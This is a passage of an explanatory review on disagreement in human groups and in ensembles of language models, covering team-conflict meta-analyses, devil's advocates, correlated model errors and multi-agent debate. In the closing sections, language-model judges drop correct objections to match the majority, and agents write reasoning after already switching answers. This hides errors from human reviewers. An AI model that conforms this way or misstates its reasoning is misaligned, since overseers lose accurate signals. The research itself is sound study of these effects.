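Assigning people to disagree has had mixed results on such tasks. The appointed devil's advocates in the murder mystery helped, but when other researchers told each member of a group to argue for a different candidate, members shared more unique facts but did not choose better candidates. They may have needed help putting the facts together. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (*Group-level integrative complexity*, 2021) asked groups of four to write a joint statement on a social question with no right answer. Groups that disagreed recognised more points of view, but they connected them better when they also had to summarise the discussion each time a new member joined.

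Nicholson and colleagues tried a form of criticism that needs no dissenter. They asked groups to imagine that their hiring decision had gone badly wrong, list possible reasons, and consider what to do about them. In two studies, this exercise helped groups exchange information and make better decisions.

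## Evidence from working teams and institutions

The groups in these experiments met once to solve a problem researchers had set, whereas colleagues in an organisation have to carry out their decision together and then argue again the following week. Researchers can't easily order real teams to disagree, so they mostly compare members' questionnaire answers about conflict with how well the team does. Most call cognitive conflict "task conflict".

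### A paradox among top managers

Amason (1996), in *Distinguishing the effects of functional and dysfunctional conflict on strategic decision making*, studied two samples of top management teams. A firm needs its managers to make good decisions and accept them, but conflict seemed to improve the decisions while making managers less likely to accept them. To resolve this, Amason separated cognitive conflict from relationship conflict. Other researchers later cited the study as evidence that cognitive conflict improves decisions.

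The correlations that De Dreu and Weingart list for this study are less encouraging. Teams with more cognitive conflict performed slightly worse ($r_{CP} = -0.11$), and teams with more relationship conflict performed much worse ($r_{RP} = -0.43$). The two kinds of conflict also tended to occur together ($r_{CR} = 0.38$). These figures are enough to estimate how cognitive conflict relates to performance among teams with the same amount of friction:

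$$b_C = \frac{r_{CP} - r_{RP}\,r_{CR}}{1 - r_{CR}^2} = \frac{-0.11 + 0.43 \times 0.38}{1 - 0.38^2} \approx 0.06.$$

The adjustment changes the sign, but 0.06 is close to zero. It is also fair only if a team can argue more about its work without creating more friction. If the arguments cause the friction, a manager who encourages them will also get more friction, so the unadjusted figure is the better guide.

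### Three meta-analyses

By 2000, management textbooks were teaching that cognitive conflict is largely useful and relationship conflict is harmful. Three teams of researchers have since pooled the surveys. The table shows the average correlation between each kind of conflict and team performance, corrected for measurement error.

| | Evidence collected | Cognitive conflict | Relationship conflict |
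|---|---|---|---|
| De Dreu and Weingart, 2003 | 30 studies | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| De Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012 | 116 studies | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| Yuan, Yin and Sun | 268 samples | −0.09 | −0.28 |

De Dreu and Weingart found cognitive and relationship conflict equally bad for performance, though relationship conflict hurt members' satisfaction more. Their average correlation between cognitive conflict and performance excludes one outlier, a 1994 study by Karen Jehn with a correlation of +0.44. Including it changes the average only to −0.20.

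Jehn also worked on the second meta-analysis, which de Wit (2013) presents in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*. It covered 8,880 groups, and the newer studies brought the average for cognitive conflict up to almost exactly zero. But members of teams with more cognitive conflict still trusted each other less (−0.45) and were less committed to the group (−0.31).

*The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun) covered more than twice as many samples and again found a small negative average. Conflict over who should do what (−0.33) and over status within the team (−0.38) was associated with much worse performance.

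A correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in team performance. The true correlation also varies widely between settings, with a standard deviation that Yuan and colleagues estimate at 0.30. If it follows a bell curve, cognitive conflict goes with better performance in about 38 per cent of settings, so it is important to know what those settings have in common.

### When cognitive conflict stops hurting

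The best-supported condition is that disagreement about the work stays separate from personal friction. De Dreu and Weingart split their studies by how closely the two were linked. Cognitive conflict had a correlation with performance of −0.10 where the link was weak and −0.35 where it was strong. Both later meta-analyses confirmed the pattern. De Dreu and Weingart suggest trust as the reason, citing Simons and Peterson's finding that the two kinds of conflict were less closely linked in teams whose members trusted each other. Even where the link was weak, the average correlation in De Dreu and Weingart's studies was negative.

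De Wit and colleagues found more favourable results for disagreement when studies measured decision quality or financial performance than when they used an overall rating of the team. This fits the laboratory evidence, since disagreement is supposed to help groups find better answers. An overall rating may also reflect whether the team was pleasant to deal with and delivered on time.

The evidence that cognitive conflict helps top management teams but harms lower-level teams is weaker than it first looked. In de Wit's analysis, cognitive conflict correlated with performance at 0.09 in 19 studies of top teams and at −0.21 in 22 studies of lower-level teams. Yuan and colleagues, with more samples, found no noticeable difference between top teams and others.

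The type of task doesn't predict the effect of disagreement any better. Jehn expected disagreement to help with complex work and hinder routine work. De Dreu and Weingart found almost the reverse: the correlation between disagreement and performance was near zero in production teams and clearly negative in decision-making and project teams. De Wit and colleagues found no difference between tasks once they accounted for other conditions, while Yuan and colleagues found the worst results in production and service work. Yuan and colleagues also found that cognitive conflict did more harm in larger teams and less in individualistic countries.

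### Disagreement about strategy

*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) pooled 78 articles on a narrower kind of disagreement, in which top managers differ over what the firm's strategy should be. This strategic dissent was associated with worse decisions and worse firm performance.

According to Rice Business' *When Conflict Leads to Worse Outcomes*, every pooled paper that made a prediction about strategic dissent predicted a benefit. This makes the negative result more convincing, because the people who collected the data were mostly hoping for the opposite.

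Samba and colleagues give two reasons. Managers who leave a meeting feeling that they have been in a fight stop listening to the other side, and they share less information. A marketing director at odds with an operations director may withhold figures that the other needs. By contrast, groups that disagreed in the pilot-selection experiment brought up more facts. But the students had nothing to gain from hiring one pilot rather than another, while a director's budget may depend on which strategy wins. Toma and colleagues' experiment with police inspectors also suggests that such stakes matter, since competition for promotion made people cling to their first suspect when colleagues disagreed.

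Strategic dissent also differs somewhat from cognitive conflict in the other surveys. Two directors can want different futures for a firm for years without ever debating them, and then their disagreement harms the firm without giving it the benefit of their arguments.

### Why the surveys look worse than the experiments

The questionnaires used to measure cognitive conflict may partly explain its negative average correlation with team performance. Members usually rate conflict from memory, and somebody who is fed up with a team may rate it poorly on everything. Yuan and colleagues found that the correlation was lower by 0.18 when members rated their own team's performance, and lower by 0.14 when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Both differences are larger in magnitude than the overall average correlation of −0.09. The choice of questionnaire mattered even more,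 with correlations 0.29 higher on one newer set of questions than on Jehn's original set. People asked how often their team disagrees probably remember the long arguments and forget the disagreements that ended quickly because somebody was right.

This can't be the whole explanation, because De Dreu and Weingart used objective measures or supervisors' ratings wherever they could and still found the most negative average of the three.

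Cause and effect may also run backwards. A team that misses its targets has more to disagree about, and more reason to look for someone to blame. Amason and Mooney (1999), in *The effects of past performance on top management team conflict*, studied 44 mid-sized public firms and treated past performance as a source of conflict in its own right. Suppose that earlier setbacks $S$ make a team both argue more and perform worse. The correlation that a survey picks up is then

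$$r_{CP} = b_C + b_S\,r_{CS},$$

where $b_C$ is what cognitive conflict itself contributes, $b_S$ is what the setbacks contribute, and $r_{CS}$ is the correlation between setbacks and conflict. With invented values of $b_C = 0.15$, $b_S = -0.5$ and $r_{CS} = 0.5$, the survey would show −0.10 even though the arguments helped. De Dreu and Weingart suspect that something like this outweighs the benefits of conflict in their data. Measuring performance some months after conflict only partly solves the problem, because a team that was failing in March may well be quarrelling in June and still failing in September.

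The remaining explanation is that cognitive conflict turns into relationship conflict, and that working teams have more time for this to happen. In a preliminary analysis, Yuan and colleagues found that the link between relationship conflict and poor performance grew stronger over time. Expecting hostility can be harmful by itself. De Dreu and Weingart describe an experiment by Carnevale and Probst in which people who expected a competitive, hostile negotiation thought less flexibly and creatively than people who expected a cooperative one.

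The two kinds of research also measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues compared groups by whether members disagreed before they talked, whereas the surveys measure how much conflict members noticed while they worked together. A team that starts with three opinions and settles them quickly may report little conflict. The surveys therefore don't refute the finding that groups decide better when their members start with different views, but they cast much more doubt on the advice that managers should stir up debate to improve results.

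### Critics with a permanent post

A few institutions have made criticism someone's job. The evidence about them is historical, with no control group, and it documents their rules far better than it shows whether those rules worked.

The Catholic Church's rules for its Promoter of the Faith are well documented, both before and after the reform of 1983. Another official now checks the accuracy of the inquiry into a candidate's life. We can only guess whether the old promoters prevented mistakes, because there is no independent list of saints to compare with the Church's. Even a sharp rise in canonisations after 1983 would not show that they had, because a pope might have relaxed the procedure in order to canonise more people.

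Intelligence forecasts can at least be checked against events. In October 1973, Israel failed to foresee an attack by Egypt and Syria. Oren recounts in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* that the official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed reliance on a single military intelligence directorate. Israel then had analysts in other bodies, including the Mossad and the foreign ministry, produce their own assessments. This was a way to get genuine dissent from people who had examined the evidence separately.

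The directorate also has a devil's advocate office, which Kuperwasser (2007) describes in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. Its staff are experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and they write papers against the analysts' conclusions that go directly to the head of military intelligence and to all major decision-makers. The office also writes about drastic changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Any analyst may also write a "different opinion" memo against the conclusions of their own department.

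Kuperwasser ran the directorate's research division until 2006, so he knew the office well, but he was also defending his own organisation. He states that the office protects assessments from groupthink, but doesn't say how many assessments it changed. He concedes that analysts seldom write the memos, and suggests that the official assessment may already include their views. They may also distrust the assurance that senior officers won't hold a memo against them, in which case the directorate has a problem because analysts are withholding their views.

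The office did not prevent the failure to anticipate Hamas's attack in October 2023. This is serious evidence against its effectiveness, but it doesn't show that the office was useless, because an assessment that its critics corrected in time would never have become a famous failure.

In the United States, CIA director William Colby proposed a similar arrangement after the 1973 war. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*, shows that the proposal never led to a decision to set one up. He argues that its lessons nevertheless helped to produce the CIA's Red Cell, a unit created after the attacks of September 2001 to challenge accepted views, and encouraged the use of *structured analytic techniques*. These are step-by-step procedures, including devil's advocacy, meant to make analysts test their assumptions. In a 2016 review for the RAND Corporation,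 Artner, Girven and Bruce found that American agencies had made little systematic effort to learn whether the techniques make assessments more accurate.

### The ritual critic

A permanent critic can lose influence as colleagues get used to the criticism. Janis's article on groupthink drew on the recollections of James Thomson, an East Asia specialist on President Lyndon Johnson's White House staff. Thomson recalled that officials with doubts about the Vietnam War could remain in the inner circle if they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the policy's basic assumptions. Johnson used to greet one of them, his aide Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Thomson also wrote that colleagues came to treat George Ball, the under secretary of state, as the resident devil's advocate on Vietnam. They occasionally asked him to make his case, and felt afterwards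 that they had given the other side a hearing.

Ball sincerely opposed escalation, and his opposition is documented. If Thomson is right, Ball's colleagues turned a genuine dissenter into an assigned one simply by treating him as such. That would be worse than Nemeth's finding that sincerity doesn't make an appointed critic effective. But Thomson's account is one insider's memory. That the ritual made Ball harmless is an inference, because Johnson may have considered Ball's arguments properly and rejected them.

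The mere fact of an objection tells a group little if the critic, however sincere, objects to everything. By Bayes' rule, hearing an objection should change the odds that a plan is bad as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{objection})}{P(\text{good} \mid \text{objection})} = \frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{good})} \times \frac{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{objection} \mid \text{good})}.$$

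Suppose that one plan in five is bad, and that a colleague objects to 80 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of good ones. The colleague's objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 20 to 50 per cent, before anyone has heard the reasons. An objection from a devil's advocate who objects to every plan leaves the chance at 20 per cent. The Israeli office writes papers about dangers that nobody thinks likely, so a minister learns nothing from a paper's arrival and has to read it to judge the danger.

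## Shared errors in groups of language models

A common worry about ensembles of language models is that their members will all give the same answer. A vote that always matches the previous one adds no information, just as an objection adds none when it comes from a critic who objects to everything. Five agents can write long, differently worded answers that all express the same opinion, so it makes sense to check whether they disagree in substance before asking whether they argue well.

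### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose three agents each answer 70 per cent of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If three agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and always err together, their majority vote is also right 70 per cent of the time. In most ensembles, the agents share only some of their errors. If the agents all give the same answer on 44 per cent of questions and answer independently on the rest, each still with a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right 74.7 per cent of the time.

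Statisticians describe this loss with an *effective number* of votes. Let $r$ be the average correlation between two members' errors. It is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always fail on the same questions. A group of $n$ members is then worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, derive the formula from the variance of an average. If each of $n$ estimates has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $r$, their average has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}(1+(n-1)r)$, the same as the average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates. The formula is therefore exact for averages but only a guide for votes.

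Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 are worth

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.44} \approx 1.99$$

votes. Hiring more judges would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed $1/r$, which is about 2.3 here.

The correlation of 0.44 was measured in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families as judges. Models are often used this way to grade other models' output. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.44 when they picked the better of two replies to a prompt. In the main task, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation on this task was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas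 independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question.

The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time on this task, although a majority of independent judges of the same quality should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on three other sets of questions the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly favours the best judge, because nobody can identify that judge without an answer key. The nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent on the main task, so a judge picked at random would usually have done worse than the panel.

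Judges might also fail together because some questions are ambiguous. Kohli checked this by shuffling each judge's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The shuffled errors had a correlation of only 0.06, so ambiguity explains little of the 0.39 correlation. Some questions may still be easy for people and hard for every model, but those should worry a user of a panel most.

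Shared errors also make unanimous verdicts less reliable. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation. By the same formula, panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, but Kohli estimated this by drawing answers at random from the pooled human responses instead of following individual people.

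### Wrong in the same way

Two models that get the same question wrong still disagree if they choose different wrong answers. This disagreement could at least start a useful discussion, as it sometimes did among the students who preferred three different wrong pilots.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another set of questions, most of them with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same wrong answer in 42 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

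These chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but some are much more tempting than others, and two strangers might well choose the same one. The gap above chance therefore overstates how much the models resemble each other in particular, though shared errors make a vote less reliable whatever their cause.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in the study, but this pattern is no reason to expect their remaining mistakes to be more varied.

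*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found that the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

Some of those right answers must have been lucky guesses, but a large group of models still seems to contain the right answer much more often than voting selects it. It resembles the pilot committees with one supporter of C, which needed some way to find out that this member was right.

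### One model asked several times

Many ensembles consist of copies of one model, which are more like one person answering several times than like several people. Ralph Hertwig and Stefan Herzog (2009) studied what a person gains from giving a second answer. They asked 101 students at the University of Basel to date 40 historical events, according to MindBlog's *How to enhance the wisdom of one* (2009). The Association for Psychological Science's *Is That Your Final Answer?* describes how some students then had to think of reasons why their first answer might be wrong and give a different one. Others gave two best estimates.

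Averaging two guesses helps when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If someone guesses that the French Revolution began in 1780 and then guesses 1800, the average is 1790, one year out. The Psychologist reports that averaging improved on the accuracy of the first guess by 4.1 per cent among students who had argued against themselves, but by only 0.3 per cent among those who had just answered twice.

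The benefit of arguing against oneself is disputed. A second guess can help only if it differs from the first, and students who weren't told to argue against themselves were more likely to repeat the date they first guessed. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions disappears on measures that don't depend on how often people repeat their guesses.

Copies of a language model often give different answers too, but how much this helps depends on the kind of mistake. In Choi and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, single copies solved 81.4 per cent of arithmetic problems, while a vote among five copies solved 99.0 per cent. On professional medicine questions, the vote raised accuracy only from 78.7 to 79.4 per cent. Arithmetic slips probably scatter over many wrong answers, so a vote removes them, but if a model has learned something false about a drug, most of its copies will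 repeat it.

### What discussion does to independence

Discussion can only make the members' answers more dependent on each other. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) measured this increase. They had three copies of a small model debate for twelve rounds, and repeated this with three different models. In a control, the copies reconsidered their own answers just as often without seeing each other's, so the comparison separates the effect of discussion from the effect of extra computation.

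On questions where the copies had disagreed at first, three copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 votes after debating, depending on the model, and between 1.70 and 2.10 after each reflected alone. Between 94 and 99 per cent of the debating groups became unanimous, compared with about 36 per cent of the groups whose copies reflected alone.

A low effective number can result from good discussion, since three people who pool their facts and find the right pilot also end with one shared opinion. But the models' shared opinion was hardly better than their first vote. In the three-round main experiment, debate improved on the initial vote by 1.2 points for two of the models and by 0.5 points for the third, a gain that could be due to chance. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection. Groups that started with a two-to-one split and became unanimous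 adopted the first majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. Their final agreement therefore provides little confirmation beyond the first majority vote.

Batra and colleagues also examined how agents came to change their answers. They made each agent answer immediately after reading the others' messages, before it had written any reasoning of its own. For copies of Qwen3.5-9B, 65 per cent of the changes made during debate already appeared in these immediate answers, compared with 22 per cent of the changes made during reflection. The agents seem to have written much of their reasoning after settling on the new answer.

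The reasoning in the messages did matter, since another agent's argument without its final answer influenced the same model about twice as much as the answer alone. All three models also gave more weight to a text when the prompt presented it as their own earlier answer, and a source's good track record influenced them more than a professor's title. People in Nemeth's experiments also reacted differently to the same words depending on what they believed about the speaker, although a label in a prompt is a much simpler cue than a speaker's apparent courage.

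### A theory in which debate changes nothing on average

Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason why debate might add so little. In their theory, an agent gives each possible answer a weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. Suppose five copies of a model each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each copy's belief in the right answer is 0.6. Each copy states one answer at random, with probabilities equal to its beliefs. Every copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each copy that gave it.

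If four copies give the right answer, the weights become 7 and 3, and the belief in the right answer rises to 0.7. If only two do, the weights become 5 and 5, and the belief falls to 0.5. On average three copies give the right answer, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6.

The same happens with any starting weights. Let $a$ be the weight on the right answer, $A$ the total weight, $p=a/A$ the belief in the right answer and $N$ the number of agents. On average $Np$ agents give the right answer, so the expected new belief is

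$$\frac{a+Np}{A+N} = \frac{pA+Np}{A+N} = p.$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, and the two effects cancel out.

Debate can make the final vote less accurate. In this example, a vote is right 68.3 per cent of the time before the debate and 66.7 per cent of the time after one round. Each copy is as accurate as before, but all five have moved towards or away from the right answer together, so their errors are now correlated.

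The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. This condition is true of identical copies that all read each other. It can fail if the agents form a line or a ring and read only their neighbours, or if they are different models.

In the experiments, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the theory predicts. The comparison between debate and voting is less clear than the overall averages suggest. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, voting led two rounds of debate only because of arithmetic, where voting scored 99 per cent and debate 76 per cent. On the other six sets of questions, debate averaged 73.4 per cent and voting 73.2 per cent. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, voting was still about 2.5 points ahead without arithmetic. Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models on similar questions and found that, on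 average, debate was ahead for two and voting for the other two.

A more basic weakness is that the agents in this theory count answers and ignore reasons. In Wason's card puzzle, someone who hears why the 7 matters should change their mind even if everyone else prefers the 4. The theory does not allow a good argument to outweigh a majority, although this is the main reason to hold a debate.

### When one right answer can win

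Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can do better than a vote. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, set their theory beside Choi's. In Hu's theory, agents treat each response as evidence about an underlying truth $\theta$. An agent that has read responses $z_1,\dots,z_n$ believes in each possible truth in proportion to

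$$P(\theta)\,P(z_1\mid\theta)\cdots P(z_n\mid\theta).$$

Suppose two answers to a question seem equally likely at first. Two agents give the wrong answer with vague reasons, each twice as likely to appear if that answer were true. A third agent gives the right answer with a clear derivation, which is ten times as likely to appear if that answer were true. The odds in favour of the right answer are then $10/(2\times2)=2.5$, a probability of about 71 per cent, though it would lose a vote two to one.

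The two theories differ over whether a right answer has more influence than a wrong one. Choi and colleagues give every stated answer the same influence. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the truth better than any alternative (a "correct seed", in Yoa and colleagues' term) and that the agents update their beliefs accordingly. Yoa and colleagues point out that the theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. Each theorem's conclusion follows largely from its assumption, and neither proof can establish which assumption fits actual models.

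Shared errors are a problem for Hu's theory too, because it assumes that responses are independent given the truth. Suppose that four agents, rather than two, give the wrong answer with equally vague reasons. The odds in favour of the right answer become $10/2^4$, a probability of about 38 per cent, and the group gets it wrong. If the four are copies repeating a single mistake, they provide only one piece of evidence, and the odds should have been $10/2$, a probability of about 83 per cent. The agents could discount the repeated answers only if they had information that the errors were related.

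Engineers have tried to give right answers more influence. Choi and colleagues first locked an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. Accuracy after five rounds was 82.9 per cent instead of 70.8 per cent, but this method requires the answer key. They also tried two methods that need no key. In one, agents kept an answer that matched the majority's, and in the other they sometimes switched to the majority's answer. Both raised the accuracy of a two-round debate to about 76.3 per cent, slightly below the 76.9 per cent of a vote without debate.

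Nguyen and colleagues tried to preserve disagreement instead. Before each round, another agent selected the responses that differed most from each other and from the majority, and passed them on unchanged. This uses disagreement already in the group, unlike a prompt that orders an agent to oppose. Averaged over six sets of questions, the method beat a plain vote for all four models, by 1.1 to 5.9 points. The agents also received confidence scores and the result of the previous vote, so the preserved disagreement may account for only part of the gain.

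Another approach is to train the critics. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, rewarded a critic according to how much it improved on the average accuracy of the agents whose answers it had read, so the reward was largest when the critic was right and the others were wrong. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose from 39.9 to 41.9 per cent. This gain was reliable but small, and a version of the same small model that its developers had trained on much more data reached 44.3 per cent.

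### Mixing different models

The obvious remedy for copies of one model that share errors is to use different models. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) cites earlier arguments that mixed groups do better because their members reason differently and make less correlated errors.

Kohli's measurements make mixing model families look less promising. Judges from the same family had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different families. Each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges, equivalent to 1.9 independent votes.

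Mixing models can also lower a group's average quality. If one model is right 80 per cent of the time and two others 60 per cent, a majority vote is right only 74.4 per cent of the time, even if their errors are independent. Whether a mixed group looks successful therefore depends on what researchers compare it with.

Models that debate a different model tend to be more accurate than models working alone. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models exchanged feedback once, and both were more accurate than single models in 19 of 21 settings, by about 7 points on average. Much of this gain may have come from reconsidering the question. Compared with models that had reflected on their own answers, both debaters were more accurate in only 9 of the 21 settings.

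The results for mixed groups are weaker when they are compared with groups of copies of one model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that most mixed groups scored somewhere between the best and the worst single-model group. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed groups did worse than the better single-model group in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a group of Qwen and Llama models scored 33.7 per cent after debate, while Qwen models debating among themselves scored 58.8 per cent. But a group of Llama and Ministral models scored 62.0 per cent on the same problems, far above the 39.3 and 20.7 per cent that the two models reached separately. Some combinations evidently work very well, but the average results give little indication of which ones.

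Wu, Li and Li (2025) are more favourable to diversity in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*. They gave three agents logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. Each agent worked out separately who was who, then the group discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers and voted. They conclude that the agents' reasoning ability and the group's diversity matter most, while changing the order of discussion or showing the agents each other's confidence matters little. They also found that majority pressure discouraged agents from correcting errors independently.

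The design used by Wu and colleagues makes it hard to separate the effects of diversity and ability. One single-model group had three copies of a strong model and the other had three copies of a weak one, while the standard mixed group had one strong, one medium and one weak model. Switching from copies to a mixture therefore changed the group's average ability as well as its diversity. Wu and colleagues call the strength of the models the dominant factor.

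*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a fairer test, using 230 mixed groups of small models. Three models debated for three rounds, and the result was compared with a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models, so both methods used the same number of answers. Debate did not beat the vote. Groups of three strong models averaged 93.7 per cent, groups of three medium models 87.0 per cent and groups of three weak models 75.6 per cent. Once ability was taken into account, adding model families brought no further benefit. Unlike in Kohli's experiment, pooling votes from several small models beat the best single one by a wide margin. Mixing models may therefore be worthwhile for a vote, even if it does not make debate better than voting.

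Different models voice more disagreement than copies of the same model. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed political and social questions. When told to challenge each other, members of mixed pairs said they leaned towards disagreement in 43.7 per cent of replies, compared with 12.0 per cent for pairs of copies. Yet in every kind of group, members ended with the option they had first chosen more than 92 per cent of the time. These were questions of opinion, so keeping an answer was not necessarily a mistake, but the result shows that more disagreement in a discussion need not change the outcome.

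Debate can make even a mixed group's creative work more uniform. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), five different models produced less varied work across sessions when they debated than when they voted. Quality scores rose from 79.2 to 85.6 in one of the two tests, so the loss of variety may be acceptable if the user needs only one good result.

Mixing may be more useful for preventing a shared bias from growing. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes this with an equation from the physics of magnets. Let $m_t$ measure the balance of opinion between two options in round $t$, from $-1$ if every agent chooses the first to $+1$ if every agent chooses the second. In a large group of identical agents,

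$$m_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{J m_t + h}{T}\right),$$

where $J$ is how strongly agents conform, $h$ is each agent's own bias towards the second option and $T$ is the randomness of their answers. The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between $-1$ and $+1$. Take a slight bias of $h=0.05$, with $T=1$. If conformity is weak ($J=0.5$), about 55 per cent of the agents end up choosing the second option. If it is strong ($J=1.5$), about 94 per cent do. The change comes around $J=T$, where conformity starts to outweigh randomness.

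Okawa tested the idea with ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano that discussed which shares to buy. With little randomness in their answers, the copies agreed within a round or two on portfolios dominated by American companies, and these portfolios earned lower returns. More randomness made the groups less likely to amplify their initial bias. Mixing different agents also made the shift towards a biased consensus more gradual. Mixing helps less when all the agents share the same bias, and Kim and colleagues' finding that models from different companies share errors suggests that this will often be the case.

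## How language models respond to a majority and to a dissenter

Agents that debate usually agree within a round or two, whether they are copies of one model or different models. A dissenting agent may give up its answer because it read a better argument, because most of the others disagreed, or because the system asked the question again. The transcripts can look much the same in all three cases, so researchers separate the causes by running the same agents again, first without the arguments and then without the other agents.

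### One exchange among seven judges

Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether short computer programs were correct. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3-max, GLM-5-Turbo, Kimi-K2.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.6. Each model gave a first verdict alone. In each of three further rounds, it read the other six models' verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. Shu determined which programs were correct by running each one through a full set of tests.

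| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Judges changing their verdict | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 39.5% | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% | 92.4% |

When a judge changed its verdict in the first exchange after seeing a clear majority, it moved to the majority's side 96.3 per cent of the time. The majority was right about more than nine programs in ten, so most of the judges that switched had been wrong, and individual judges became more accurate. The group's accuracy hardly changed, because the vote had already outweighed their mistakes. Debate corrected two of the 291 majority verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, which could easily be chance.

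The debate removed the disagreement that had signaled most of the majority's errors. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs. The judges had disagreed about 16 of those, so sending split verdicts to a human reviewer would have caught those 16. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22 programs, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. One judge had found a real bug but dropped the objection, explaining that "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

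Shu also added outside evidence by running each candidate program on a fifth of its tests and replacing one judge's vote with the result. A single vote can change the outcome of a seven-member panel only if the panel is split four to three. Replacing each judge in turn gave 2,037 trials per round. Before the debate, the test result changed the outcome in eight trials, always for the better, although these involved only two programs. After one round of debate it changed none, because almost no close votes were left. A test result used as a vote is therefore more useful before the agents see each other's answers.

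These figures come from fairly easy programs. Shu had to drop any program for which a judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 of 600. The judges had split four to three on 28.5 per cent of the dropped programs but only 3.4 per cent of those kept. Most of the unreadable replies came from Doubao-Seed-1.6, but the other six judges converged in the same way without it, with unanimity rising from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round.

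### A second look without peers

Shu tested whether conformity caused the lost disagreement by repeating the first exchange with progressively less content. Each repetition used the same first verdicts on 280 programs.

| What each judge saw before deciding again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| (First verdict, alone) | 43.2% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 83.6% |
| Invented verdicts, drawn at random | 78.2% |
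| The others' real verdicts, without reasoning | 89.6% |
| The others' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% |

Having the judges look again without any peers produced about four fifths of the rise in unanimity. Most of these programs were easy, so a judge that made a mistake the first time probably often gave the usual verdict the second time. Seeing the others' reasoning as well as their verdicts added 4.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Persuasion may not explain all of this small increase, because the reasoning also made the prompt longer.

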